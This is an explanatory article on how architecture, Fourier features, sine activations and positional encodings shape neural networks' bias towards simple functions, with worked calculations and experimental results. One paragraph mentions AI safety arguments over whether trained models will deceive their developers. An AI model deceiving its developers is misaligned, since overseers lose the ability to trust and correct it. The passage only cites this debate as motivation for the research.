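# How neural network architecture and input encoding change the bias towards simple functions, and what this means for AI safety arguments

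## What a simplicity bias is and how it is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step, using a procedure called gradient descent, to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples closer to the correct ones. A simplicity bias is a tendency of this process to produce simple functions when more complicated ones would fit the examples just as well. Networks with far more weights than training examples usually give good answers on new inputs instead of fitting the noise in the old ones. Classical statistics did not predict this, and a simplicity bias is one of the main explanations for it. The strength of the bias and the meaning of "simple" depend on how engineers build the network and encode its inputs.

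Counting the possible functions shows why a learner needs some such tendency. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) study functions that take seven bits as input and return one bit. There are 2^7 = 128 inputs, and a function can assign 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^128 functions (about 3 × 10^38). Suppose a learner is given the correct outputs for 64 of the inputs. The other 64 outputs could still be anything, so 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit the training data perfectly, and only one of them is right on every input. A learner that picked among them at random would, on average, get half of the unseen outputs right. Trained networks do much better than this when the target function is simple, but lose that advantage when it is very complicated.

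Many functions can fit the same training data, and an inductive bias is whatever makes a learning process settle on one of them rather than another. It can come from the architecture, the optimization method, the error measure or an explicit penalty on large weights (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024, *Neural Redshift*). A linear model has an extreme inductive bias. It learns from few examples, but it generalizes correctly only if the target is linear. No inductive bias helps everywhere, since the "no free lunch" theorems show that all learners do equally badly when averaged over every possible target. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards functions that are simple by some stated measure, and it helps to the extent that the functions people want to learn are simple by that same measure.

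### Three claims that share a name

Papers use "simplicity bias" to mean different things. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), it means that the learning dynamics tend to converge to simpler functions among the many that fit the data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), it is a property of the probability distribution that a learning setup induces over functions. A survey of the field in an appendix to *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) distinguishes between biases in the map from weights to functions and biases in the learning dynamics. This distinction is worth keeping, but within the learning dynamics we also need to distinguish what a network learns early in training from what it has learned by the end.

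Start with networks that nobody has trained. Draw the weights at random, and the network computes some function or other. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that this function is f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[the network with weights θ computes f] p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the distribution that supplies the weights, and the bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. To estimate P(f), one draws many networks and counts. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this for seven-bit inputs and found that every function that came up often was a simple one. They expected the pattern from a bound in algorithmic information theory,

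P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the architecture but not on f. The bound applies when the map from weights to functions has a short description and many settings of the weights give the same function. It does not prove that a given architecture has a bias. It limits the form that a bias can take, so somebody still has to measure.

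The number a is the slope of the prior, and small changes in it have large effects. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has probability 2^(−aK), the total probability at complexity K goes as 2^((1−a)K). With a = 1, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. With a = 0.8, a level 100 bits more complex is 2^20 (about a million) times more likely, even though each function there is much less likely than a simple one. Mingard and colleagues argue that ordinary networks have a close to 1, and that a learner with a slightly weaker bias would mostly learn complicated functions that happen to fit the training data.

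A separate claim is that networks learn the simple parts of a function before the complicated parts. The best-known version is spectral bias, the tendency to learn slowly varying (low-frequency) parts of a function before rapidly varying ones. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, named it and demonstrated it on sums of sine waves. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, study training runs in which the error stays flat, drops, and goes flat again. On each plateau, the network computes something that a smaller network of the same design could compute, and each drop brings roughly one more working part into use. The same architectures can also train without these plateaus from a different random start.

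Another claim is that the function at the end of training is simple. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on datasets in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks still performed perfectly when the researchers scrambled all the complex features, but did no better than guessing when they scrambled the simple one, so the networks relied on the simple feature alone. The bias can also favour a function simpler than the true one. If the training inputs contain random errors, the best rule for predicting from the noisy inputs is often smoother than the true function, and *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, tend to do worse at recovering the true function as the gap between the two grows.

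A bias towards simple functions in randomly initialised networks may not carry over to trained ones. If training consisted of drawing random networks until one fitted the data S, the prior would carry over, with each function f that fits having probability P(f)/P(S) and every other function zero. But networks are trained by gradient descent, which may preserve, distort or erase the bias of the random start, as Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*. The learned function can also become more complex during training. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time. On 40-bit strings with random labels, both learned increasingly complex functions as training went on, and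 the transformers finished with simpler ones than the LSTMs. On two collections of film reviews, complexity again grew in both, but the transformers did not finish with simpler functions.

### Four ways to put a number on simplicity

One family of measures uses frequency. Fourier analysis writes a function as a sum of sine waves, and a function that wiggles a lot needs large waves of high frequency. Teney and colleagues evaluate a network on an evenly spaced grid of inputs, find the size c(k) of the wave at each frequency k, and take the average frequency weighted by size:

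C(f) = Σ k·c(k) / Σ c(k)

A function with a wave of size 3 at frequency 1 and a wave of size 1 at frequency 9 scores (3×1 + 1×9)/4 = 3. The same calculation works with polynomials of increasing order in place of waves. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* fits these polynomials to trained networks and finds that the effective degree of the fit correlates with how well the networks generalize, across architectures and datasets.

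For functions of bits there is a more direct measure. The sensitivity of f at an input x is the number of positions where flipping that one bit changes the output:

s(f, x) = Σ 1[f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)], summed over i = 1, …, N

The average sensitivity of a Boolean function with N input bits is the number of single-bit flips that change its output, averaged over all 2^N inputs. Dividing by N gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output.

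Parity, the function that reports whether the number of ones is even or odd, has the highest possible sensitivity. Any flip changes the number of ones by one and so changes the answer, which makes the sensitivity N at every input. A function that copies the first bit is near the low end. Only flipping that bit changes the answer, so the sensitivity is 1 at every input, however long the string. The sensitivity of majority, which reports whether there are more ones than zeros, varies by input. With seven bits, a single flip can change the answer only for the 70 strings with three or four ones. Each of these has four such flips, so the average sensitivity over all 128 strings is 70 × 4 / 128 ≈ 2.2.

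| Function of seven bits | Average sensitivity | Inputs where no single flip changes the output |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 128 |
| Copy the first bit | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | about 2.2 | 58 |
| Function chosen at random (expected values) | 3.5 | 1 |
| Parity | 7 | 0 |

A function's average sensitivity is also an average frequency. If we write bits and outputs as +1 and −1, every function of bits is a weighted sum of parities over subsets of the bits. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) uses this expansion. The size of each subset serves as the frequency, and average sensitivity equals the sum, over all subsets, of the subset's size times its squared weight.

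Compression gives a measure with a different flavour. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. No algorithm can compute it in general, so researchers use a stand-in. List the function's outputs in a fixed order of inputs, which for seven bits gives a string of 128 symbols, and run a Lempel-Ziv compressor over it. The compressor cuts the string into "words" and stores them in a dictionary, and a string with many repeats needs few words. Valle Pérez and colleagues use

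K(f) = log2(n) × [W(x) + W(x reversed)] / 2

where x is the string of outputs, n is its length and W counts the words. A constant function gets log2(n) by definition. With n = 128 that is 7, and a function whose string needs ten words in either direction scores 70. (Teney and colleagues simply take the size of the dictionary.) The order of the inputs affects the result, though Valle Pérez and colleagues find the effect negligible when the order is itself simple, such as counting upwards in binary.

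Zhang and colleagues instead measure simplicity by counting units. They treat a layer's output as a sum over units, and call a solution simpler if a network with fewer units could compute the same function. What counts as a unit depends on the design. In a purely linear network, the measure is rank, the number of independent directions in the input that affect the output. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, it is the number of filters, and in a model built on attention (explained below), it is the number of attention heads. In a network of ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, it is the number of kinks in a piecewise-linear function. Copying the first bit takes one ReLU. Seven-bit parity takes at most seven, because if s is the number of ones, the zigzag s − 2·max(0, s−1) + 2·max(0, s−2) − … + 2·max(0, s−6) alternates between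 0 and 1 as s goes from 0 to 7. Unlike the other measures, this one depends on the architecture, so changing the architecture can change which functions count as simple.

### Where the measures disagree

Parity shows the problem most clearly. No function is more complex by sensitivity, yet parity has a short description, "count the ones and say whether the total is odd". It is also simple by Lempel-Ziv compression. For three bits, with 1 for odd, the outputs in counting order are 01101001. Each further input bit doubles the string by appending a copy with every symbol flipped. Mathematicians call the result a Thue-Morse word, and *On repetitiveness measures of Thue-Morse words* (2020) proves that a standard Lempel-Ziv method (slightly different from the one in the formula above) splits the word for n bits into exactly 2n phrases. For seven bits that is 14 phrases, but the string has only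 128 symbols, too few for the compression to look impressive. For twenty bits it is 40 phrases for more than a million symbols, while a random string of that length would need roughly 50,000.

Bhattamishra and colleagues note that functions of low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, but functions of low Kolmogorov complexity can have high sensitivity. Parity, for example, has a short description, but flipping any input bit changes its output. The choice of measure therefore affects comparisons between architectures. Random LSTMs compute parity on short strings far more often than random transformers do, which suggests that LSTMs have a weaker simplicity bias if simplicity means low sensitivity, but not if it means short description length.

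Average sensitivity can mislead even when sensitivity is the right general idea. Copying the first bit has a lower average than majority, whose average grows like the square root of N, so it counts as simpler. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, find the opposite order for transformers on long inputs. They look at the whole distribution of sensitivity over inputs, especially the number of inputs where no single-bit flip changes the output (the last column of the table). They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many such inputs once the strings are long enough. Parity and copying the first bit have none, so the weights that compute either one occupy zero volume in weight space, and the paper concludes that transformers cannot learn either function for arbitrarily long strings.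 Majority has exponentially many such inputs, and transformers learn it reliably in their experiments. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* adds that average sensitivity extends poorly to functions with real-valued outputs and does not capture how language models behave, since every token has some influence on their output and the first and last have the most.

Das and colleagues describe "several inequivalent notions of simplicity" in the literature. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists half a dozen competing definitions and finds no consensus, but expects them to agree closely outside specially constructed functions. Teney and colleagues do find close agreement across the random networks they sampled. This is some evidence that the definitions usually agree, but it is weaker than it seems, because many of those networks compute functions that are simple by every measure.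 The sample therefore provides little evidence about functions on which the measures disagree. Paren avoids the problem by referring instead to a feature's "availability", meaning how easily a network can extract and use it. The term is useful for describing experiments, but as an explanation it would be circular, because "networks learn the features that are easy for networks to learn" is true of any network.

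### The parts of a transformer

Much of the evidence on architecture concerns transformers or their components. The description here is of the simplified version that Kövér and colleagues analyse, and commercial models differ from it in detail.

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words in a language model and single bits in the experiments above. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. To this it adds a positional encoding, a vector that depends only on the token's place in the sequence, so the same word gives different inputs in third and tenth place. Attention then moves information between positions. Each position computes a score for every position in the sequence, the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the position uses the weights to average vectors computed from all the positions. A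 model runs several of these operations, called attention heads, side by side. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, multiplying its vector by one matrix, applying an activation function and multiplying by a second matrix. The activation function is a fixed nonlinear function of a single number, such as the ReLU. Without it, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to compute a correction. Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a steady range from layer to layer. A full model stacks many rounds of attention and feed-forward layers, and a final step computes the answer from the last vectors.

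Laboratories change architecture and input encoding from one generation of models to the next, and some arguments about AI safety depend on how these changes affect the simplicity bias. People use these arguments to predict a trained model's goals from which goals count as simple in training, and have argued both for and against expecting models that deceive their developers. An argument that relies on the prior over functions needs different evidence from one that relies on the order of learning, but both need a measure of simplicity that holds for the architecture in question. A short description is not a sufficient measure, because parity can be described in one line and transformers trained on examples of it still fail to learn it.

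## Fourier features and the order in which frequencies are learned

Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. They tracked how much of each wave the network had reproduced during training, and found that it learned the low-frequency waves first. It did so even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest, although fitting the large waves first would have reduced the error sooner. They also nudged a trained network's weights in random directions, which damaged the high-frequency waves much more than the low-frequency ones. High-frequency waves need precisely set weights, so they occupy a small part of weight space, and randomly drawn weights will rarely produce them.

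A calculation for very wide networks explains the order in which frequencies are learned. It also shows how to change that order by encoding the input differently, without changing the network.

### Why slow waves come first

Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, and let e_i = f(x_i) − y_i be its error on training example i. Gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors, with step size η, changes the weights θ by

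Δθ = −η Σ_j e_j · ∂f(x_j)/∂θ

Changing the weights to correct one output moves the others too. For a small step, the output at x_i moves by the dot product of ∂f(x_i)/∂θ with Δθ, and the error there moves by the same amount:

Δe_i = −η Σ_j K(x_i, x_j) e_j, where K(x, x′) = ∂f(x)/∂θ · ∂f(x′)/∂θ

K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). K(x, x′) is large when a weight change that raises the output at x′ also raises it at x. In an ordinary network, K changes as the weights change. The paper showed that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, K stays fixed during training and depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights.

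With K fixed, the errors on n training examples split into n patterns that shrink independently of one another. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the n × n matrix of kernel values, and each has an eigenvalue λ. One step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, so after t small steps

error along the eigenvector ≈ e^(−ηλt) × its starting value

Cutting the error to 1% of its initial value takes ln(100)/(ηλ) ≈ 4.6/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.1, that is about 46 steps for λ = 1 and about 4,600 steps for λ = 0.01. If training stops after 500 steps, the error for λ = 1 is negligible, but 61% of the error for λ = 0.01 remains.

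For inputs spaced evenly around a circle, the eigenvectors are sine waves, and λ falls as the frequency k rises. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues measured this effect in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) by training networks on one wave at a time until the error fell to 5%. Training time grew roughly as k² in all four set-ups, with fitted exponents between 1.94 and 2.15. Two of the networks were shallow, one had five hidden layers, and one had ten hidden layers with residual connections. A wave of ten times the frequency therefore takes about a hundred times as long to learn, the same ratio as between λ = 1 and λ = 0.01.

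The exponent depends on which parameters are trained. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) shows that when the biases are fixed, λ can fall as j^(−4) for the j-th eigenvector, so a component with ten times the frequency takes ten thousand times as long to learn. The kernel in this case inverts four derivatives. Differentiating sin(jx) four times multiplies it by j⁴, so the kernel divides it by j⁴. If the biases are trained too, the kernel gains a term that inverts only two derivatives, and λ falls as j^(−2) again.

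Learning speed also depends on the density of the training data. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020), Basri, Galun and colleagues derive that the time to learn a wave of frequency k is proportional to k²/p*, up to logarithmic factors, where p* is the density of training inputs in the sparsest region. A network can therefore take four times as long to learn the same wave in a region with a quarter of the data density.

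### Fourier features

Rahaman and colleagues found one condition under which high frequencies become easier to learn. If the inputs lie on a curve that winds through a space of higher dimension, a function that varies slowly across the space can vary quickly along the curve. Fourier features put the inputs on such a curve deliberately. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, studied networks that take a position, such as the coordinates of a pixel, and return what is there, such as its colour. Given raw coordinates, these networks produced blurry images. The remedy was to replace the coordinates v with

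γ(v) = [cos(2πBv), sin(2πBv)]

Here v has a few coordinates between 0 and 1, and B is a matrix with m rows. Each row b_j holds one frequency for each coordinate, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The network receives the resulting 2m numbers instead of v.

When the inputs are raw coordinates, the kernel of an ordinary fully connected network is a function of the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, so its value depends on where the origin is. Tancik and colleagues found that a plain network could fit a bump centred on zero but struggled with the same bump moved to one side.

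After the mapping, every input has the same length, because cos² + sin² = 1 for each row of B. For inputs of equal length, the kernel depends only on their dot product. The identity cos α cos β + sin α sin β = cos(α − β) turns this dot product into

γ(v)·γ(v′) = Σ_j cos(2π b_j·(v − v′))

This sum depends on the positions v and v′ only through their difference. The network's kernel is a function of the sum, so it also depends only on v − v′ and is the same across the whole image. On evenly spaced points around a circle, the eigenvectors of such a kernel are sine waves, and each wave's eigenvalue is the size of the kernel's Fourier component at that frequency.

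The width σ sets these eigenvalues. With many rows, the average cosine approaches its expected value under the normal distribution:

γ(v)·γ(v′)/m ≈ exp(−2π²σ²|v − v′|²)

This is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/(2πσ). Across an image 512 pixels wide, that is about 81 pixels for σ = 1 and about 8 pixels for σ = 10. Its Fourier transform is also a bell curve, with width σ. Waves with up to roughly σ cycles across the image therefore have large eigenvalues and are learned quickly, while waves with many more cycles have small ones. The network then spreads the power at each frequency over neighbouring frequencies, and deeper networks spread it further, so a few hundred random frequencies can cover the whole band.

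Low frequencies come first in this scheme only because the random frequencies have mean zero. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that spectral bias is a bias towards the principal modes of the input data, the directions in which the inputs vary most. It derives this for very deep networks in a linear approximation, and gives Fourier features with a non-zero mean frequency μ as an example. The average cosine is then a bell curve multiplied by a wave of frequency μ. Its spectrum peaks at μ, so the network learns components near μ before lower-frequency ones. Anyone who argues from spectral bias that training favours slowly varying functions therefore has to specify how the inputs are encoded.

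### Choosing the width

Tancik and colleagues tested the mapping on 512 × 512 images, training on a quarter of the pixels and measuring the error on other pixels. The scores below are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels. Each 10-decibel increase divides the mean squared error by 10.

| Input to the network | Natural images | Images of text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 19.32 | 18.40 |
| One wave per coordinate | 21.71 | 20.48 |
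| Waves along each axis, with frequencies in a geometric series | 24.95 | 27.57 |
| Random Fourier features | 25.57 | 30.47 |

Random features cut the squared error by a factor of about 4 on natural images and about 16 on images of text, which have more sharp edges. The best σ was 10 for natural images, 14 for text, and 4 or 5 for reconstructing medical scans from projections. The encoding in the third row of the table did worse than random features, partly because its waves run only along the axes. In a separate test on single sine waves at various angles, it did better on waves along the axes than on those between them, so an encoding can favour directions as well as frequencies.

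When σ, the standard deviation of the frequencies, is too small, the network underfits and produces a smooth image. When σ is too large, the training error falls almost to zero, but the network fills the gaps between training pixels with noise, because the kernel is so narrow that each training pixel hardly affects its neighbours. In one dimension, the researchers drew the frequencies from four differently shaped distributions and found that only the standard deviation mattered, since all four traced the same curve from underfitting to overfitting.

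When the frequencies in B were trained along with the other weights, they barely moved from their starting values, and the results did not improve. Gradient descent does not correct a bad σ, so researchers have to choose σ themselves, usually by trying several values on held-out data.

A larger network does not fully make up for a signal outside the band. *Grids Often Outperform Implicit Neural Representations at Compressing Dense Signals* (2025) fitted Fourier feature networks to random images with frequencies capped at a set limit, on a scale from 0.1 to 0.9. Increasing the network from ten thousand parameters to a million raised the score from 21.65 to 56.53 decibels at a limit of 0.5, but only from 16.78 to 21.03 at 0.9.

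The method is still in use. *PINNeval* (2026), a benchmark for networks that solve physical equations, gives all its architectures random Fourier features as input to counter spectral bias. Its formula leaves out the factor 2π, so its width parameter corresponds to 2πσ in the formula above.

### Sine waves inside the network

Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions*, replaced the ReLU with a sine in every layer. Each layer of their design, SIREN, computes sin(Wx + b). The first layer resembles a set of Fourier features with trainable frequencies, since its weights act as frequencies and its biases as phases. A constant ω₀ multiplies the weights so that the sines go through several periods over the input range. They found that ω₀ = 30 worked in all their applications.

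The later layers take sines of sums of sines, which can create frequencies that the first layer lacks. How fast the frequencies grow from layer to layer depends on the weights. A sine is nearly a straight line for small inputs, so it barely changes their frequencies, but inputs larger than about π produce higher frequencies. Sitzmann and colleagues therefore draw the initial weights of a layer with n inputs uniformly between −√(6/n) and √(6/n). This gives the input of each sine a standard deviation of about 1, so the frequencies grow only slowly. Less careful choices gave poor accuracy and slow training. Teney and colleagues suggest that this initialization works because it matches the complexity the network is biased towards to the frequencies typical of natural images.

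SIREN and a ReLU network with sinusoidal input features both reproduced a single image, but only SIREN also reproduced the image's derivatives accurately. On a 300-frame video, SIREN reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of close to 30 decibels, about 5 more than a ReLU network.

A sine network still favours some frequencies over others. *Simple initialization and parametrization of sinusoidal networks via their kernel bandwidth* (2022) derives from the tangent kernel that such a network acts as a low-pass filter, passing low frequencies and blocking high ones, with a cutoff set by ω (the counterpart of ω₀). When networks were trained on a signal made of two frequencies, their final errors fell into three groups, as expected if a network captured neither frequency, one or both. But in some runs the error dropped from one level to the next during training. This could not happen with a fixed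 cutoff, so training must have moved it.

A mismatch between a network's frequency band and its target can also disrupt the usual order, in which networks learn low frequencies first. *Improving Accuracy and Efficiency of Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) trained a standard four-layer SIREN on an audio clip dominated by high frequencies. The network learned neither the high frequencies nor the low ones, even though it could represent the low ones. *Spectral Bottleneck in Sinusoidal Representation Networks* (2025) finds that SIREN's kernel still concentrates on low frequencies before training. Its remedy is to add noise to the initial weights, and the size of the noise then has much the same effect as σ. Similarly, when weights are sampled at random, larger weights make a sine network's functions more complex.

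### A network with no preferred frequency

Raising σ spreads the weight more evenly over the frequencies. Teney and colleagues built the limiting case, a network whose single hidden layer has one sine unit for each frequency and fixed input weights. Training adjusts only the size and phase of each wave, so the trainable numbers are the Fourier coefficients of the network's function. The network can represent any picture on its grid. With random coefficients, its functions look like white noise.

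When they trained it on 40% of the pixels of a 64 × 64 photograph, it fitted those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the remaining pixels looked random. This happens because cosines of every frequency on the grid, added with equal weight, cancel at every separation except zero, so the kernel K(x, x′) is close to zero for any two different pixels. Correcting one pixel therefore leaves the others near their random starting values. The eigenvalues are all about equal, so the network learns all frequencies at about the same rate. It behaves much like the learner in the earlier counting argument, which picks at random among all the functions that fit.

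Gradient descent is therefore not enough to make a network prefer simple functions, and it may not be necessary either. Earlier researchers drew random weights for ordinary networks, kept the draws that fit the training data, and found that these generalized well without gradient descent. Teney and colleagues could not reproduce this result with their Fourier network. Both kinds of network can represent complicated functions, but most weight settings of an ordinary network give simple ones.

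### Where the theory stops

The derivation assumes a squared error, small steps of plain gradient descent, and a network so wide that its kernel hardly changes. In practice, a network's internal features change during training, which changes the kernel, as the moving cutoff of the sine networks illustrates. Tancik and colleagues trained their image networks with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight, and note that their approximation does not cover Adam.

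The other assumption is that the eigenvectors are sine waves, which holds for evenly spread inputs of low dimension. Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, tested a case where it can fail. They trained networks to solve the Poisson equation, which gives, for example, the shape of a stretched string under a load. The network's input is the whole load, sampled at many points along the string, rather than a single position. They computed the kernel late in training, with Adam's rescaling included. For fully connected networks, each of the kernel's eigenvectors looked like a random mixture of sine waves, so individual waves did not have their own learning speeds. Apart from the lowest frequencies, the error fell at the same pace at every frequency and levelled off at the same value.

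A standard plot of relative error by frequency would still seem to show spectral bias in these results. The true solution's high-frequency components are small, so a uniform absolute error is a larger fraction of them. For example, an error of 0.001 is 0.1% of a component of size 1 but 50% of a component of size 0.002. Researchers who report only relative errors can mistake this difference for slow learning at high frequencies.

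The training data can also create an order of learning. Ainslie and colleagues show that in a linear model trained by gradient descent, the error at each frequency shrinks at a rate equal to the variance of the training loads at that frequency. Their deep linear network, trained with Adam on loads with equal variance at all frequencies, learned the solution to machine precision. When trained on smooth loads, which have little variance at high frequencies, the same network stopped improving well short of that precision.

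For high-dimensional inputs, most of the evidence is indirect, because computing a full Fourier spectrum takes too much computation. Rahaman and colleagues used 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and added a wave to the correct labels as noise. Low-frequency noise worsened the results on held-out digits, but high-frequency noise hardly affected the best held-out score reached during training, because the network learned to tell the digits apart before it learned the noise. Something like spectral bias therefore occurs in 784 dimensions, though the experiment does not show that the k² rule holds there.

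Frequency needs a new definition when inputs are discrete. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) stress in *Spectral methods* that the Fourier transform has to suit the structure of the data. For strings of bits, the parities introduced earlier serve as the waves. A language model reads tokens, which have no natural spacing, so a "slowly varying" function of its input has no meaning until we specify which inputs count as neighbours.

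## Positional encodings, tokens and number formats

Positions in a sequence, unlike the words themselves, have a natural spacing, so position 7 lies between 6 and 8. Position is therefore a coordinate, like a pixel's, and a designer who encodes it usually has to choose frequencies. The encoding affects which positional rules a language model learns easily, such as "look at recent words", "look three places back" or "look at the first word".

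Several such rules often fit the same short training sequences. If every training sequence has ten tokens, "copy the seventh token" and "copy the token three places before the last" give the same answer, but on a sequence of twenty tokens they copy different tokens. Length generalization, meaning success on sequences longer than those in training, is therefore good evidence about which rule a model has learned.

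### The main schemes

An attention head computes a query q_i and a key k_i from the vector x_i of the token at position i. Position i attends to each position j according to the score q_i·k_j, divided by a constant. In a language model, position i can only attend to itself and earlier positions. If x_i describes only the token, the score does not depend on the distance between i and j, so designers have tried several ways to add positional information.

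The original transformer added a position vector p_i to each token vector, made of sines and cosines of i with frequencies in a geometric series. This is the one-dimensional version of an encoding that Tancik and colleagues tested on images. Some later models, including GPT-3, learn a separate p_i for each place. In both cases, the score is proportional to

(x_i + p_i)ᵀ W (x_j + p_j)

where W combines the matrices that produce queries and keys. The part p_iᵀ W p_j makes absolute rules such as "look at place 1" easy. With learned vectors, a fixed offset is harder, because nothing ties the match between places 10 and 7 to the match between places 11 and 8.

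*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) describes other schemes, which add to the attention score a term that depends on the distance between tokens. The T5 model learns a table of bonuses b(i − j), in which all distances beyond a threshold share one entry. ALiBi builds in a preference for recent tokens by subtracting a penalty m(i − j), where m is a fixed number. With m = 1/2, the penalty for a token ten places back is 5, which multiplies its weight before normalization by e^(−5), or about 0.007.

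Most current language models use rotary encoding (RoPE). It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates pair m by an angle θ_m times the token's place. By the trigonometric identity behind Fourier features, the score then depends on position only through the distance r = i − j:

score ∝ Σ_m [a_m cos(θ_m r) + b_m sin(θ_m r)]

The numbers a_m and b_m depend on the two tokens. A typical head has 64 dimensions, which give 32 frequencies with wavelengths from about 6 to about 47,000 tokens. A head can give its highest score to a particular offset by aligning the waves so that they peak there. *LLM Biases* (2026) shows that the resulting preference does not have to favour either recent or early tokens.

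A language model can also have no positional encoding, an option known as NoPE. It can still compute positions, because position i attends to exactly i tokens. If an attention head averages over these tokens equally, and the start marker contributes 1 and the others 0, the average is 1/i.

| Scheme | Easy rules | Hard rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sine waves added to tokens | Absolute place | The same rules on longer sequences |
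| Learned vector for each place | Absolute place | Anything beyond the longest training sequence |
| T5 table | Recency, short fixed offsets | Telling distant places apart |
| ALiBi | Recency | Fixed offsets beyond the previous token |
| Rotary | Fixed offsets | Offsets that change with length |
| None | Matching by content | Positional patterns early in training |

### Training on short sequences and testing on long ones

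Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained a single attention head to copy the token K places before the last one. Training sequences had 8 to 16 tokens, and guessing would succeed 5% of the time. With K = 1, the heads with rotary and learned encodings both reached 100% accuracy on the training lengths. The head with learned encodings fell to about 7% as soon as sequences exceeded 16 tokens, while the rotary head still scored 83% at length 48.

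The learned encoding fails because positions 17 to 48 never occur in training, so their vectors never receive a gradient. The head keeps attending to a fixed position within the trained range. Stretching the trained vectors over the longer sequence did not help. The rotary score does not depend on absolute position, so the offset that scores highest at length 16 also scores highest at length 48, unless an offset that is possible only in the longer sequence scores higher.

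Accuracy with rotary encodings still declines as sequences get longer, because the softmax spreads its weight over more tokens. For K = 3, the weight on the correct token in a sequence of length L was close to 1/(1 + 0.0096(L − 1)), which is 0.87 at length 16 and 0.69 at length 48. If the same curve held at length 4,096, the weight would be about 0.02, although the weight fell more slowly with wider heads.

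ALiBi reached about 97% with K = 1 but only 11–13% with K = 2, because its penalty grows with distance and so always favours the nearer token. A T5-style table could pick out both offsets, but its accuracy fell as low as 44% on long sequences. The outcome also depends on other parts of the architecture. When Singh and colleagues removed the softmax, the rotary head scored 96% on the training lengths but 7% at length 48.

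Rotary encoding looks much worse in an earlier comparison. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) trained models of about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including copying, sorting and addition. For most of the tasks, they trained on lengths up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40. Models with no positional encoding ranked first overall, followed by those with T5's table and then those with ALiBi. Rotary and sinusoidal encodings did poorly.

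The two results are compatible if the tasks need different rules. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) proves that a relative encoding generalizes exactly under two conditions. The required offset must be the same at nearly all positions far into the sequence, and the encoding must be able to give that offset the highest score. ALiBi fails the second condition when K = 2. Copying a list of n words fails the first, because the word to copy is about n positions back, and n varies. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) similarly describes rotary encoding in practice as attending a fixed distance back, and notes that this may impair length generalization.

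An attention head can also find its target by content. In an induction task, the model looks for an earlier copy of the current token, at any distance, and predicts the token that followed it. The positional theory predicts that models will not generalize on this task, but they do, because they match tokens instead of counting positions. An encoding that makes one positional rule easy can therefore leave a model's behaviour unchanged if a content rule fits the data just as well.

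### Which frequencies a model uses

Rotary encoding provides a range of frequencies, and training determines which ones the model uses. For two tokens a distance r apart, the wave cos(θr) falls until r = π/θ and then rises, so beyond that point it repeats the values it gave to shorter distances. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) calls the range of distances up to π/θ the frequency's field. Lower frequencies have a wider field but separate neighbouring positions less sharply. If the useful information lies within W positions, the best single frequency is π/W, the highest one whose field still covers W.

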